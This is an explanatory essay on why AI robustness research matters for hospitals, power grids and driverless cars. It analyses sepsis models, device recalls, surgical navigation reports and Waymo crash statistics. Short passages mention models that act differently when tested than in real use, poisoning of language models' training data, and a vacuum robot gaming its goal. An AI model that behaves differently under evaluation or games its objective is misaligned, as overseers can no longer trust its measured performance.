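# Why AI safety research and robustness engineering matter when essential services depend on AI

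## What is the argument for AI robustness research in essential sectors?

AI robustness research studies how to keep AI systems performing acceptably in unusual, degraded or hostile conditions. The usual argument for it is that reliability matters more when the stakes are higher. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from transformative technologies, makes this argument in its introductory page *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. A laptop that crashes or gets hacked is little more than a nuisance to its owner, but it matters far more that an AI system does what people want when it controls a car, a pacemaker or a power grid.

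Power grids, transport and health care are essential sectors because interrupting them quickly endangers life or the economy. The argument for robustness research concerns their growing dependence on AI. A service depends on AI to the degree that it would stop or worsen if the AI disappeared or gave wrong outputs, given the fallbacks that remain. A fallback is a simpler mode, backup system or person that takes over when the AI is unreliable. A hospital that can go back to paper within an hour depends less on its software than one that cannot, even if both run the same program.

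### The 2015 letter and its research agenda

The argument took its public form in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January, and by 11 January more than 70 researchers had signed an open letter, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the centre's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, attributed the timing to rapid progress in image recognition, speech recognition and autonomous vehicles, which had made effects on society that once seemed distant look close. The central demand of the short letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 11,000 people eventually signed it, including the founders of DeepMind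 and the deep-learning researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Elon Musk, who also signed, gave $10 million for research grants on 15 January, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

The signatures show wide agreement that the research was worth doing, but little more, since nobody asked the signatories how much to spend on it or what to give up for it, and the letter doesn't mention hospitals or power grids. A more detailed companion paper with the same title, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), divides the technical work on robustness into four areas, each corresponding to a way a system can fail to do what its builders intended.

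Verification means proving that a system has certain formally stated properties, to answer the question "Did I build the system right?" Programmers have done this for some conventional software, including the operating-system kernel seL4. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For a lane-keeping car, φ might be that the camera is clean and the road markings are visible, and ψ that the car stays between the lines.

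Even if such a proof is flawless, the car can still leave the road. Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?" φ may be false that morning because snow covers the markings, or ψ may have been the wrong thing to ask for. Russell and colleagues borrow a textbook example of the second problem, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. Proofs cannot rule out this kind of mistake in general, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against.

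Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders. Russell and colleagues expected AI to make up a growing share of attackers' possible targets as it moved into critical roles, and they warned that verification protects a system only as far as the assumptions behind the verification hold. Control is the fallback when other safeguards fail, and it addresses the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" It includes ways for people to keep meaningful authority over a system already in operation, such as a safe handover from an automated car to its driver.

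*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) still organises much of its material around validation, verification and control.

*Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), published two years after the letter, made the link to essential services most fully. It was based on a presidential address to the main American AI society by Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who had signed the letter. Dietterich argued that AI technology was not yet robust enough to support self-driving cars, surgical robots, control of the power grid, stock trading or weapons.

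### Six premises, and what would refute them

None of these authors numbered their premises. Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Essential services are coming to depend on AI.
2. AI systems fail in ways that ordinary testing misses.
3. The harm from these failures grows with dependence.
4. Research can reduce that harm.
5. Those who deploy AI will not fund enough of this research unprompted.
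6. Public awareness of how AI fails also reduces harm.

The conclusion is that society should fund robustness research and tell people how AI systems in essential services fail. Evidence could overturn any of the argument's premises.

Essential services could use more AI without becoming more dependent on it. This would be the case if hospitals and utilities could switch their AI off and carry on at much the same standard, or if regulators kept learned models away from important decisions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to the second position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They reviewed about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as insurance and criminal risk, and found that most still ran on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. They expect slow adoption to continue wherever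 errors are costly. Their sample is weak evidence about grid control or driving, however, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) judge in *Load-Bearing* that adoption in American infrastructure is already moving faster than the safeguards. A major reason Narayanan and Kapoor give for slow adoption is that testers find it hard to anticipate every condition in which a complex model will operate. This is the argument's second premise, so they dispute only the first.

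If models generally performed about as well in new hospitals, cities and seasons as they did in earlier trials, that would be evidence against the claim about testing. A sector that gave up its fallbacks and passed more and more decisions to AI, without a rise in damage from AI failures, would be evidence against the link between harm and dependence.

Russell and colleagues compared research spending to home insurance, where a modest outlay makes sense as long as the chance of a fire is not negligible. They were defending research on AI that might one day surpass people at most tasks, and the dispute was over how likely that was. The analogy fits essential services less well, because insurance pays out whether or not anyone understands fire, while research spending is wasted if it produces nothing usable. The fourth premise, that research helps, would fail if methods that did well in laboratories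 made no difference in actual use, or if extra staff and backup equipment bought more safety for the same money.

The claim about funding is economic. It would be wrong if carmakers, hospitals and utilities already spent so much on research that another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm, including harm to people who are not their customers.

The claim about awareness would be wrong if people who knew how a system fails caught no more of its errors than anyone else, or if warnings drove them away from a system that was safer than the alternative. The claim is also distinct from Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the public should be represented in decisions about AI, which is a matter of fairness whether or not it prevents accidents. Informing people is also different from reassuring them. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee of the US National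 Academies expressly declined to advocate broad public trust in safety-critical systems that contain learned components.

The argument depends mostly on its first four premises, and parts of it could fail without defeating the rest. The case for research would hold even if awareness proved useless. If deployers were already spending enough, the research would still be valuable, and only the call for outside money would fail.

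### Why a learned model is hard to test

Conventional software starts from a written specification. An engineer decides that a heating controller must shut off the boiler above 90 degrees, a programmer writes the rule, and a tester tries 89, 90 and 91. From those three tests, the tester can infer much about how the controller will behave at other temperatures, because the rule treats all temperatures above the threshold the same way.

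A learned model contains no such rule. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model's outputs match a set of examples closely enough. As the National Academies committee explains, those examples are the specification. Developers use learned models to recognize pedestrians because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make up a pedestrian, but without a written rule, testers have no threshold to probe.

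Engineers cannot test every possible input. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible versions. Many conventional programs also have too many possible inputs to test, but their specifications let engineers sort the inputs into classes or prove a result for all of them at once. The committee points out that good coverage is hard even to define for camera or radar data, because every input lies far from every other and because many developers train on data collected for another purpose.

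Sampling can provide evidence that a system is reliable, but confirming a very low failure rate takes a great many trials. If a system has a true failure rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a billion, a tester therefore needs about three billion clean trials. One in a billion is the baseline error rate the committee gives for safety-critical systems. The committee compares this with the best image classifier it knew of on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. That classifier was 97% accurate, so the two error rates differ by a factor of 30 million. The comparison is loose, because misreading one photograph does not necessarily cause a crash, and a car's camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian. Still, somewhat better training will not close a gap that large, and the committee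 concludes that existing learning methods cannot close it alone.

Even three billion trials without a failure would be evidence of reliability only in conditions like those tested. Distribution shift is a difference between the data an AI system learned from and the conditions in which people use it. The committee's example is an X-ray that shows a disease absent from the training data. Ideally the system would flag the image as unfamiliar, but with current methods it is hard to tell whether the training data covered a given input. Attackers can also create unfamiliar inputs, called adversarial examples, by making small changes that cause a model to err.

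Dietterich gives two reasons to doubt that developers could close the gap by modelling the world more completely. First, nobody can list every precondition of even a simple action. A car engine, for example, needs fuel and a charged battery, but also a tail pipe with no potato in it. Second, roughly, a learned model's error rate rises with the model's complexity and falls with the amount of training data, so a model of everything would need an impossible quantity of examples. A newer difficulty is that some general-purpose models can distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to a press release on the International AI Safety Report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

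People have no complete specification either, but a driving examiner can pass them after a short drive around town because the examiner knows from a lifetime's experience that people who can handle one task can generally handle the next. Vision systems, as Dietterich observes, sometimes make errors that no human would make, so a good result on a sample of tasks is weaker evidence of how they will perform on the rest.

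### Error, malfunction and attack

A navigation app can fail in three ways. An error is a wrong output from a working system, such as directions down a street that closed last week. A malfunction is a breakdown of the system or something it depends on, as when the phone loses its signal and the map freezes. An attack is deliberate interference, as when a prankster floods the app with false reports of a traffic jam to keep cars off a particular road.

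All three may look the same to the driver, but they need different remedies. Better training data may reduce errors but won't restore a dead signal, and a backup server will give the same false reports as the main one.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably under unusual, degraded or hostile conditions, and it has to cover all of them. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. The National Academies committee applies it to components that stay accurate under a *known* range of disturbances, which an engineer can test. Dietterich's list includes mistakes by human operators, badly stated goals, cyberattack, errors in the system's model of the world, and things the model leaves out altogether. Dietterich is particularly interested in the last item, because it would remain even if engineers dealt with all the others, and no test plan can list it. A product that is robust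 in the committee's sense may therefore fall well short of robustness in Dietterich's.

### How harm can rise while the failure rate falls

The third premise can look wrong at first sight. If AI systems improve every year, harm from their failures ought to shrink. Whether it does depends on three other quantities besides the failure rate:

expected loss = decisions × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches × cost of each uncaught error

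A hypothetical ambulance service receives a million calls a year. At first, a model ranks a tenth of them by urgency, and a dispatcher reviews each ranking. Some years later, the model is five times as accurate and ranks every call, but the service has cut so many dispatchers that those who remain catch only half of the errors.

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the model ranks | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
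| Error rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Errors | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share dispatchers catch | 90% | 50% |
| Errors that reach a patient | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected loss at $10,000 each | $1 million | $10 million |

The error rate fell by 80%, but the expected loss rose tenfold, from $1 million to $10 million. To keep the loss at $1 million through accuracy alone, developers would have had to cut the error rate to 0.02%. If dispatchers had still caught nine in ten errors, the loss would have been $2 million, so most of the increase came from dispatchers catching fewer errors.

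The switch may still have reduced harm, because dispatchers also made errors when they ranked the other 900,000 calls unaided in the early period. If 0.2% of those rankings harmed a patient, total harmful errors fell from 1,900 to 1,000. If the rate was below 0.1%, the switch made patients worse off. In either case, research becomes more valuable as dependence grows. Halving the model's error rate would save $500,000 a year at the start and $5 million a year later. The averages also hide the risk of a common-cause failure, in which a single fault affects every call at once instead of causing errors spread evenly over the year.

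### Checked advice and automatic action

The dispatchers' review in the first column makes the AI's output advice rather than action, because a person can catch an error before it has any effect. If the output takes effect automatically, people may not notice an error until they see its consequences.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four arrangements for AI in infrastructure. People can set the goals and limits within which the AI works, approve its actions before it proceeds, supervise it as it acts alone and override it if necessary, or have no routine involvement. They consider the difference between approval and supervision crucial because approval makes the person part of the decision. Their scheme is a proposal based on standards and crisis research, not experiments, but it helps explain why human approval cannot be required everywhere. For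 example, balancing the load on an electricity network can require action within milliseconds, which is faster than any operator can respond.

Organisations become more dependent on AI when it acts automatically because they reorganise around it. If the ambulance service's model failed in the early period, dispatchers would rank calls by hand, somewhat more slowly, as they already did every day for most calls. If it failed later, there would be too few dispatchers, and those who remained would be out of practice.

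Advice can drift the same way without anyone deciding that it should. Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when their own judgement would have been better, and the International AI Safety Report lists it as a concern, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A dispatcher who approves every ranking without reading it is not checking the system. Dependence therefore has to be measured by what people would actually do if the system were wrong or absent, not by whether an organisation chart shows a human reviewer.

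## How does AI fail in hospitals and medical devices?

Most medical AI interprets images. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the 903 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed as authorised by August 2024, and found that 77% were for radiology. Other systems score patients for the risk that they will deteriorate, or show surgeons where an instrument is inside the body. Chatbots answer medical questions and draft notes, and attackers can corrupt the language models behind them by poisoning their training data. A clinician usually decides what to do with the output, but a surgeon, who acts on a navigation display at once, has less time to check it than a radiologist has to check a scan.

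The most useful evidence of AI failure comes from early-warning scores, because hospital databases store each score alongside what later happened to the patient. Researchers can check the scores against the outcomes.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. It is a leading cause of death in hospitals. Prompt treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to tell from other illnesses in its first hours. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical-records software to more than half of American hospitals, released a model that calculates a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

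A sepsis model's sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom it flags, and it depends on where the hospital sets the threshold. The area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

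Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), yet it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, so it added little to what clinicians were already doing. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives. This is true, but a higher threshold would also have caused the model to miss even more cases.

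The hospital and the definition of sepsis both changed between Epic's analysis and the Michigan study, so distribution shift may not explain the whole drop. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to two choices Epic made in development. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and it dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model trained this way can score well by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. In the terms of the 2015 research agenda, this was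 partly a failure of validity, because the developers had trained the model to predict the wrong thing.

The same model provided better evidence of shift in early 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The researchers did not measure accuracy. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

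### The updated model at four health systems

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four American health systems. The study used scores the model produced in live use across 227,091 visits and stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

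| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who were flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

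The new version beat the old one at every site on the same patients. The old one's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the same score still means different things at different sites. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than the intended 40% of sepsis cases. The new version did best where more of the sepsis began before patients reached a ward, and worst at the two large referral centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

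The 60% figure also leaves some patients out. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count yet, which excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

A second difficulty is that an alert can affect the outcome it is meant to predict. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run the old and new models silently, with no alerts, but could not, because the hospitals depended on the models for clinical care. Michigan had managed without its alerts in 2020, so this later dependence is a small piece of evidence for the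 argument's first premise, that services are coming to depend on AI.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran the updated model silently, without alerting clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 across 198,494 visits and stays, so the results from the four live systems are probably not just an effect of the alerts. Across three standard definitions of sepsis, the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 and the number of patients with sepsis from 2,366 to 5,832.

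Their study also shows why a good AUC is not enough. If a model is well calibrated, about 60 in 100 patients given a 60% risk develop the condition. AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any threshold. A doctor who read the score as a percentage would have overestimated many patients' risk.

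### Why most alerts are false

Even a fairly accurate model gives mostly false alarms if the condition is rare. In Michigan's figures, 410 of every 10,000 patients develop sepsis. The model flags 60% of them and 17% of the other 9,590. The right-hand column applies the same model to a hypothetical ward where 40% of patients develop sepsis.

| | 4.1% develop sepsis | 40% develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|
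| Patients with sepsis | 410 | 4,000 |
| Correctly flagged (60%) | 246 | 2,400 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,590 | 6,000 |
| Wrongly flagged (17%) | 1,630 | 1,020 |
| Share of flags that are right | 13% | 70% |

The model is the same in each column. At Michigan, staff must check seven or eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Half of the flags would be right if the model flagged only 2.6% of the patients without sepsis instead of 17%. Among the four health systems, the model ranked patients better at MetroHealth than in Oregon, but a smaller share of its flags were right at MetroHealth because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

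These figures count each patient once, whereas the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and a nurse has to deal with each alert as it arrives. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospitalisations both ways, using a version of the model not tuned to local patients. Taking the highest score for each patient, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Part of the difference arises because, for patients with sepsis, the first method uses only scores from the eight hours before onset, which leaves out any earlier false alarms.

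Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for several hours to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this practice, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. A false alarm early in a patient's stay could silence a later, correct alert.

False alarms take up nurses' time, can lead to unnecessary antibiotics and can teach staff to ignore alerts, as Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) note in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians. In the loss formula for AI errors, ignoring alerts raises the share of errors nobody catches, even if the model gets no worse.

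### Moving a model between intensive-care units

Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, measured distribution shift more directly, using records of 216,536 intensive-care stays from one Swiss and two American databases. They first compared 48 measurements that change during a stay, such as blood pressure and breathing rate. Between any two databases, 18 to 29 of these differed significantly on every summary statistic they checked. With so many patients, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so they also measured the size of the differences. Seven measurements differed by a medium or large amount between the two American databases, compared with 16 and 18 between each American database and the Swiss one.

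They then trained models on one database and tested them on another. Without modification, the imported models had AUCs of about 0.60 to 0.69, while models with the same design trained on all the local data reached 0.70 to 0.77. The imported models' AUCs were 0.06 to 0.13 lower, a substantial loss. But even the locally trained models were mediocre, largely because sepsis is hard to predict.

A hospital with few records of its own may do better with a model trained elsewhere. For one model design, a version trained on an American database scored 0.69 on Swiss patients, while a version trained on 5% of the Swiss data scored 0.57. Training on all of the Swiss data raised the local score to 0.75.

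Hospitals have several options between importing a model unchanged and building one from scratch. The usual choice is fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model using some local data, but Tranchellini and colleagues found that it consistently did worse than the alternatives. With little local data, it was better to retrain the imported model fully. With a moderate amount, the most dependable method was domain adaptation, which trains a model on both hospitals' data while pushing it to represent their patients in similar ways. With plenty of local data, pooling all the records or training only on local ones did as well or better.

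These results come from old records, so they show what improves prediction but not what improves care. They also do not necessarily count against Epic's local tuning, because Mass General Brigham trained its version on about 250,000 local visits and stays, far more data than hospitals usually have when they turn to fine-tuning. The results modestly support the argument's fourth premise, because research identified a common practice that performs badly and found better ones.

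### What device recalls show

Recalls cover every kind of device on the FDA's list. About 97% of those devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a trial on patients. Windecker and colleagues found that 56% of the devices had a reported clinical study, and only 12 of those 505 studies were identified as randomised.

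In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 of them. Of these events, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 concerned delays or loss of function.

About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues put at about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. That figure is a share of recalls, not of devices. About 3.4% of devices were recalled within a year, some of them several times. The comparison with other devices may also make AI devices look worse than they are, because many were so new that any recall by late 2024 had to be an early one.

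In two studies, recalls were more common among AI devices with less evidence of testing before sale. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study, 7.8% for devices without one, and 7.2% for the 180 devices whose documents didn't make clear whether there had been one.

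The threefold gap mostly disappears once other differences enter the calculation. For devices with missing study information, the adjusted hazard of recall was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52. A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and the model's assumptions. This one includes 1, so the data are compatible with no link at all, and also with a strong one. Estimates of the chance that a typical device would face a recall within a year overlap almost completely:

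| Clinical study | Estimated one-year recall risk | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 3.7% | 1.2% to 12.7% |
| None | 4.9% | 1.6% to 16.8% |
| Information missing | 5.4% | 1.6% to 19.2% |

The uncertainty arises partly because there were only 43 recalls to divide among more than 30 possible causes. The statistical method also deliberately shrinks weak effects towards zero. Hardware probably matters too. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with physical equipment, against 2.1% of software-only products, and after adjustment this was the largest effect in the study (hazard ratio 4.45, credible interval 1.92 to 10.66). If equipment makers are also less likely to publish clinical studies, some of the apparent benefit of testing comes from the absence of hardware that can fail. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference, which may help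 explain why the link they found looks stronger.

Recalls are a poor measure of harm, so clinical studies may prevent harm even if they don't reduce recalls. A flawed algorithm that nobody investigates is never recalled, and a company that monitors its products closely may recall more of them.

### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary then distributing it, announced the addition of machine learning. According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change. Since then it has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The reports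 from late 2021 to November 2025 describe injuries to at least 10 patients, most of them allegedly after the system misled surgeons about an instrument's position. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Both stroke patients have sued. One suit alleges that the product was arguably safer before the AI was added, and one alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the claims. Acclarent denies them and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of any causal connection between the injuries and the navigation system or its AI. It says the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong.

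Integra is right about what one report can prove. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, sometimes describe the same incident twice and cannot establish blame on their own. The same surgeon performed the operations in both lawsuits, so the suits are not independent evidence about the device. Acclarent described the AI as identifying anatomy and plotting the shortest valid path between two points. The system had tracked instruments for years without AI, so a wrong position on the screen could have come from a part that doesn't use it.

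Still, the roughly ninefold rise in annual reports needs an explanation. To tell whether the device became more dangerous, an investigator would need to know how many operations surgeons performed with it before and after the change. If use of TruDi also grew ninefold, the rate of reports stayed the same. Publicity about AI or a lawsuit could also have prompted hospitals to report problems they would once have ignored. But many incidents may go unreported, so the true number of injuries could be higher. Because sinus surgery carries its own risks, the investigator would also need to compare the injury rate with that of similar operations done without the system.

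Direct tests of accuracy are more informative, but few exist. In UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024), surgeons saved images from TruDi during routine operations, and one of them estimated how far the displayed position was from the real one. The error was under 1 millimetre in 80% of cases, which is better than earlier reports for such systems. This is reassuring about typical performance, but injuries are likely to come from the rare large errors, which the 80% figure does not describe.

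Reports about other devices need the same caution. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA since 2021 about products on its AI list, but only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them, concluded that its device had missed one event, and attributed some of the others to problems displaying data. Such reports can help investigators decide where to look, but they can't be used to work out how often medical AI fails.

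### Trials in which AI helped

The best evidence that medical AI benefits patients comes from randomised trials of breast screening and colonoscopy, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. An early analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

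Later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert position paper, reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%, with no significant rise in false positives. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, but most of the additional ones were small and invasive, the kind that screening is meant to catch. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those that screening missed. That difference was not statistically significant, but it makes it unlikely that the AI was missing many more dangerous cancers.

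MASAI tested software and radiologists working together in actual use, which a test on stored images cannot do. Its success could also make screening programmes more dependent on AI, since a programme that needs 44% less reading can employ fewer radiologists, and those who remain may lose skill.

Sepsis alerts have also helped in some trials, despite their false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients in which staff saw a sepsis flag and a pharmacist was notified automatically. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, up from 22.5. The trial tested the flag and the pharmacist together, so these improvements can't be attributed to the software alone. In a trial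 at a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of a sepsis alert called TREWS at five hospitals, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. However, the study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly, and those who did may have differed in other ways or had patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points after the introduction of another system, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of other improvements made at the same time. For Epic's model, Dutta and colleagues found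 only one study suggesting better outcomes. It reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after the alert began, but it identified patients from billing codes. If the alert led staff to notice more mild sepsis, the death rate could have fallen simply because more mild cases were counted.

The gap between how well a system performs alone and how much it improves care has been widest for language models. In a randomised trial that Abdelqader and colleagues describe, doctors who could consult a language model diagnosed no better than doctors with conventional resources, although the model alone outperformed both groups. In another study, of difficult cases, clinicians who used a research system called AMIE produced better lists of possible diagnoses than clinicians who used ordinary search tools. The models' scores in isolation would not have predicted that doctors would benefit in the second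 study but not in the first.

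## How do driverless cars fail, and does a low crash rate settle the matter?

Unlike most medical AI, driverless taxis have a long record of harm in actual use, which researchers can compare with that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, has the largest record. Its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so they depend on AI more than cars with driver-assistance systems, whose drivers can step in but may trust the system too much.

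Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. It compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
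|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Anyone injured | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| A pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | −93% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, so the fleet's long-run average over that distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. If the human figure is right, even 8.8 is 85% below it, so luck cannot explain the gap.

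Waymo has apparently prevented more injuries as it has driven more miles on city streets, which suggests that more dependence on AI does not necessarily mean more harm.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To calculate a benchmark crash rate for human drivers, Waymo's researchers divide the number of crashes police recorded in the counties where its cars operate by official estimates of the miles people drove there. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so the researchers weight each part of a city by its share of Waymo's own driving.

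The comparisons with human drivers count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A Waymo car that crashes after 100 miles has the same rate as each of them, but comparing it with one crash in 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous.

Crash records are also more complete for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whereas people never report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, its cars still had about 74% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such adjustment, so it probably understates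 the human rate.

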